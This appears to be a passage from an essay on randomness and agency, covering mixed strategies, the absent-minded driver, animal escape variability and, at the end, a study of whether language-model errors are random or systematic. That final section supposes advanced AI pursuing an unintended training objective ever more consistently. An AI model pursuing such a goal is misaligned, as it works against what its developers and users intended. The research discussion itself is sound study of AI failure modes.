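Abel and colleagues' rule only requires plasticity and actual empowerment to be above zero. Taking the smaller of the two turns the rule into a score, which peaks at intermediate randomness. Only two other measures do the same. Most of the rest rise or fall steadily as randomness increases, or don't change.

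### Peaks from the formula and peaks from the system

The easiest way to get a peak is to multiply a randomness score by one minus that score. For the bit-matcher, h(e)(1 − h(e)) is zero for both the copier and the coin-flipper, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when h(e) = 0.5, at an error rate of about 0.11. But any continuous score that is zero at both ends and positive in between must peak somewhere, and where it peaks depends on the formula. Squaring h(e) moves the peak to an error rate of about 0.17, and squaring 1 − h(e) moves it to about 0.06. The matcher's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one of these formulas over the others.

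The control score peaks for a similar reason. It multiplies how often errors happen by how improbable each one is, and that improbability falls as errors become more frequent. The smaller of plasticity and empowerment also peaks because of its formula, since one quantity falls as the other rises.

A peak of this kind is only as well justified as the claim that agency needs both responsiveness and randomness. That claim is reasonable, since something that ignores the world isn't responding to it, and something that the world fully determines seems to add nothing of its own. But a system can have both without combining them in any interesting way. Suppose a box has two outputs, a copy of the world bit and a coin toss. It has one bit of responsiveness and one bit of randomness, and their product is the highest possible for a two-bit action. Putting a copier and a coin in the same box doesn't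 make an agent, yet it gives the maximum score when each scores zero alone.

The switch's score peaks for a different reason. Kicks raise it at first because they let the switch reach a state it would otherwise never visit. Self-prediction doesn't penalise a lack of randomness as such, since a deterministic cycle of 16 states scores 4 bits.

The integrated information that Aguilera and Di Paolo calculated also peaks because of how the system behaves. In their model, cooling the magnets has the same effect as strengthening their influence on one another, so the critical point, where integrated information diverges, lies at an intermediate level of noise.

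Peaks like these are discoveries about particular systems and could have turned out otherwise. The switch's peak disappears if kicks and falls are equally likely, and complexity-entropy diagrams have different shapes for different families of systems. Neither a switch nor a block of magnets is an agent. Supporting Chvykov's suggestion would require a plausible agent and a reason why noise makes it more of an agent. The most promising reason is that noise might help it achieve its goals.

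### Goals that call for randomness

In a Markov decision problem, an agent repeatedly observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent sees the whole state and knows the rules, some deterministic policy is optimal. The expected payoff of a random choice is the average of the payoffs of the actions in the mix, which can sometimes equal the best of those payoffs but never exceed it. The agent can therefore replace the mix with the best action in every state without lowering its expected payoff.

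Randomness can help an agent when an opponent predicts its choices. In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the player who wants them to differ chooses heads with probability p, and the opponent knows p but not the individual choices. The opponent will always choose the likelier side, so the player wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. If p = 0.7, the player wins 30% of the time. The best policy is fully random, with p = 0.5, and wins 50% of the time.

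With unequal stakes, the best policy is less random. If the player wins two coins for an unmatched heads and one for an unmatched tails, they should choose heads a third of the time, and the entropy of each choice is h(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits. In both versions, the player needs to be unpredictable to this opponent, so a pseudorandom generator works as well as true randomness if the opponent can't work out its seed.

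Randomness can also help an agent with no opponent but a poor memory. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning the trip home from a bar. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and on reaching one, the driver won't remember whether there was another before it.

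A fixed plan must do the same thing at both exits. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so no fixed plan gets the driver home. Suppose the driver instead continues with probability p at each exit, deciding separately each time. The expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives an average payoff of 1.25. The highest average payoff is 4/3, which the driver gets by continuing with probability p = 2/3 at each exit. The driver then gets home 2/9 of the time, reaches the motel 4/9 of the time and takes the wrong exit 1/3 of the time. Each decision has about 0.92 bits of entropy, so the best amount of randomness is high but below the maximum of 1 bit.

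Randomness helps here because it lets the driver act differently at two exits that seem identical. Tossing a coin once in the bar to choose between the two fixed plans wouldn't help, since the expected payoff would be between their payoffs of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein, following an earlier result by Isbell, prove that randomness can do strictly better than every fixed plan only if the agent can't tell apart two points on the same path. If a driver merely forgets a traffic report, for example, some fixed plan does at least as well as any random one.

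A pseudorandom generator is a less natural substitute for true randomness in this problem than in matching pennies. If its state changed after the first exit, the state would record how many exits the driver had passed. A driver who could read it would have the memory he is assumed to lack, and could get home every time.

Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the best plan seems to change once the driver reaches an exit. Under the 2/3 plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so on reaching an exit it seems natural to believe it is the first with probability 0.6. With that belief, a driver choosing a new probability of continuing for both exits would do best with 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. A simple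 calculation supports them. If the driver expects to follow the original plan at the other exit, continuing and leaving at this one both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the plan.

Exploration is another common reason for random behaviour. Suppose a learner has 100 pulls to divide between two levers. The first always pays one coin and the second always pays two, but the learner initially believes the second pays nothing. On each turn, it pulls the lever it thinks is worse with probability d, and otherwise pulls the one it thinks is better. If d = 0, it never discovers the better lever and earns 100 coins. It earns about 182 on average if d = 0.1, but only 150 if d = 0.5, because it keeps returning to the worse lever. An intermediate amount of randomness is best among these policies. But a learner that tried each lever once and then kept pulling the better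 one would earn 199 coins without randomness.

More generally, one can treat what a learner knows as part of the state. If the learner also starts with definite probabilities for the possible worlds, the problem becomes fully observed, and an optimal policy needs no randomness. But finding that policy may take too much computation, so random exploration can be a sensible shortcut.

### Animals that are hard to predict

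Predators gain from predicting their prey, just as the opponent in matching pennies gains from predicting the player. A startled fish bends into a C shape and darts away from the disturbance. The tentacled snake exploits this by startling the fish with a part of its body further back, so that the fish darts into the snake's mouth. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) uses such cases to argue that fully predictable behaviour can't survive natural selection. On this view, much of the variability in animal behaviour is an evolved trait that the brain controls.

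Brembs also helped test whether a fly's variability is just noise. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) attached fruit flies to an instrument that measured their attempts to turn. Thirteen flies flew on the spot for 30 minutes inside a plain white cylinder, where turning had no effect on what they saw. Two control groups of 13 could rotate their surroundings by turning. One group saw a single black stripe and the other saw an evenly dashed pattern.

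The flies in the white cylinder kept making sudden turns although nothing around them changed. If simple noise at a constant rate caused the turns, the gaps between them would vary like the gaps between a Geiger counter's clicks, but there were too many long gaps for that. A simulated noise source whose rate varied at random produced long gaps but didn't reproduce the order in the flies' records. Shuffling the gaps significantly changed a measure of structure for the flies but not for the simulation. Nonlinear forecasting models also predicted the flies' turning better than linear ones, which suggests an unstable process that amplifies small differences.

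Maye and colleagues conclude that the fly's brain actively generates much of the variation. Their evidence against simple noise is stronger than their evidence for any particular mechanism, because ruling out several models of noise leaves others possible. Their forecasts of the gaps were also weak overall, although forecasts of the raw turning force were much better. If the conclusion is right, a fly is hard to predict partly for the same reason the weather is. That would be evidence that unpredictability is useful, more than evidence that stochasticity is, and Maye and colleagues accept that the underlying process may be deterministic. Martius and colleagues suggest something similar about animals in general, based on their deterministic robots.

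Cockroaches flee unpredictably, but mostly in directions that avoid the threat. Domenici, Booth and colleagues (2008), in *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories*, startled five cockroaches with puffs of air between 75 and 93 times each. The animals mostly ran in one of four directions, at about 90, 120, 150 or 180 degrees from the threat. Another 86 cockroaches, each tested once, showed much the same pattern. If all four directions were equally likely, a predator would face two bits of uncertainty, and none of the four would take the cockroach towards it. Completely random directions would be harder to predict, but some would lead towards the predator.

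The reason for the four directions may be something other than keeping a predator guessing. *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* (2023) proposes that several directions could be good because of the time that prey need to turn and the point where the predator's attack ends.

Comparisons between species also leave room for other explanations. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, simulated attacks on wild desert rodents and calculated the entropy of their escape paths. Two species of jerboa, which hop on two legs, scored −9.94 and −12.60, and jirds, which run on four, scored −13.91. Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities such as position, so only the differences matter. Only the first jerboa species differed significantly from the jirds.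 The jerboas also spent more time in the open, which Moore and colleagues interpret as a sign that they evade predators better, but the study did not test them against real predators.

An experiment with real predators found no clear benefit from unpredictable escape. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, built robotic prey that fled when a predatory fish, the blue acara, came within 27 centimetres. In each fish's 20 trials, the prey either always fled at the same angle or fled at an angle that varied at random. The fish caught both kinds of prey equally quickly. Fish that could anticipate the escape direction adjusted their approach speed to it, while the others approached at an intermediate speed and accelerated harder during the chase.

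This doesn't refute the logic of matching pennies, because the fish didn't have to choose a direction before the prey moved. A predator has less need for prediction when it can see where its prey is going and correct its course. The prey's randomness might still have made the fish use more energy, and it might work better against a predator that has to commit to a single strike.

People seem to have more trouble catching virtual prey that moves erratically. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* (2020) summarises one study in which people caught predictable targets more often. But in a virtual-reality study, erratic movement made people less accurate only when the target combined it with predictable movement. Similarly, in the wolf experiment, the wolf was hardest to escape when it mixed chasing with random motion.

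Growing up near predators can make flies' behavior more varied. Krama, Munkevics and colleagues (2023), in *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival*, raised some fruit flies with jumping spiders and others without. When the adults spent 12 hours with a spider, 62% of those raised with spiders survived, compared with 30% of the others. Their preferences for turning left or right also varied more, at 0.11 on the paper's scale compared with 0.08. A drug that blocks production of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, reduced survival among flies raised with spiders to 35% and the variability of their turning preferences to 0.10.

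But Krama and colleagues measured how much the flies differed from each other, not how unpredictable each fly was. If half the flies in a population always turned left and half always turned right, the population would vary as much as possible, yet anyone who had watched a fly before could predict its turns perfectly. The flies raised with spiders also turned less often, so something other than variability may have helped them survive.

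There is good evidence that animals vary their behaviour in structured ways, but less evidence that they evolved to do so because it makes them unpredictable. *State-dependent mortality can enhance behavioral unpredictability* (2020) notes that such variability can be heritable but its adaptive significance is "little understood". Brembs's general claim is therefore plausible but goes beyond what the experiments show.

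### Whether a random action is the agent's own

Even if randomness helps an agent, it may not make the agent's actions more its own. If chance determines what someone does, the result seems a matter of luck. Brembs quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who wants actions to happen for reasons and not by chance. Brembs also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks a random event fits the idea of free will no better than a lawful one. Brembs agrees that randomness isn't enough, and points out that nobody holds people responsible for harm they cause through random convulsions during an epileptic seizure.

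A common reply, which goes back to William James, divides a decision into two stages. The first generates options, partly by chance, and the second selects among them according to the agent's reasons and desires. If five options come to mind, each with a 50% chance of being good, an agent that can recognise a good option will have one to choose about 97% of the time. Selection removes most of the randomness that matters to the goal, but chance still determines which of several equally good options the agent picks.

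The comparison with a seizure doesn't apply to the two-stage account, because random convulsions don't pass through any selection. Some luck remains, since the agent can't choose the best option if it never comes to mind, and chance may determine whether it does. The account also doesn't show that the first stage has to be random. A deterministic process that generated the same variety of options would give the second stage just as much to choose from.

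Another reply is that a system can control when and how it varies, even if it doesn't control each result. Brembs describes experiments in which a beam of heat punished tethered flies for turning in one direction, and they learned to turn only in the other. Sea slugs can also learn to make their feeding movements more regular. Both animals start out variable and become more predictable with practice.

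Rats can also switch to random behaviour when an opponent makes it useful. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats play against computer programs that tried to predict their choices. Against weaker programs, the rats used their experience to outguess the opponent. Against one they couldn't outguess, they switched to a random mode, choosing without regard to previous results. According to HHMI, the team's research institute, some rats got stuck in the random mode, but the researchers could restore strategic play by manipulating activity in one brain region.

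In a competitive game in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (2019), people also switched toward random choices after losing, and those who switched most strongly were less successful overall. The paper suggests that random choice is still a safe default against a strong opponent, because it limits how much the opponent can gain by predicting the player's choices.

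The bit-matcher shows why this kind of control matters more than the amount of randomness. Suppose in half the rounds, the matcher wins if its action matches the world bit. In the other half, an opponent sees the world bit and tries to predict the action, and the matcher wins if the prediction is wrong. The matcher knows which kind of round it is in.

A matcher with a fixed error rate e, up to one half, wins 1 − e of the ordinary rounds. In contests, the opponent always predicts a correct copy, so the matcher wins only when it errs, which is a fraction e of the time. Its overall success rate is therefore 50% at every error rate. A matcher that copies in ordinary rounds and tosses a coin in contests wins 75% of the time. Its average entropy is 0.5 bits per round, the same as for a matcher that errs 11% of the time in every round. Average entropy therefore doesn't distinguish these two matchers,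 even though only the coin-tosser limits its randomness to the contests, where it helps.

On this second reply, therefore, randomness can be part of agency, but agency doesn't require any particular amount of it. The best policy would have no randomness if no rounds were contests, and would be fully random if every round were. Controlling randomness isn't sufficient for agency either, because a simple circuit could carry out this policy. Someone who attributes agency to the rats but not to the circuit could point out that the rats learned for themselves when random play was useful.

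### Random and systematic errors in AI models

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether their errors look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like inconsistency. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, or scatter in its answers, rather than bias. It is zero for a model that always gives the same wrong answer. It can rise even when a model makes fewer mistakes. For example, if error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

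The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models, all from 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and they usually answered each question at least 30 times. Errors were more incoherent on questions that needed longer reasoning. The difficulty of those questions doesn't fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent but similarly accurate.

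The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

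For programming, Hägele and colleagues scored each test that the code had to pass as 0 or 1. On that scale, a bit-matcher with error rate e has a bias² of e² and a variance of e(1 − e), so its error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is 1 − e. That is 89% for the matcher that errs 11% of the time, 50% for the coin-flipper and zero for the matcher that is always wrong. Error-incoherence separates systematic failure from random failure, which entropy can't do. But rare random errors produce a higher score than frequent ones, so a high score doesn't mean that a model behaves randomly most of the time.

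The models' randomness also seems less useful than the rats' random play. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts at the same science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same, so the average was more accurate than a typical single attempt. These tasks had no opponent to outwit, so random errors only reduced accuracy. They would also lower a model's MEG for the goal of answering correctly.

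Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than through consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. However, their tasks had clear correct answers, and they don't think the models' training objectives differed much from what people wanted. If developers train a model towards the wrong objective, Hägele and colleagues expect the resulting bias to dominate as the model improves, because a more capable model would pursue that objective more accurately and with less variation.
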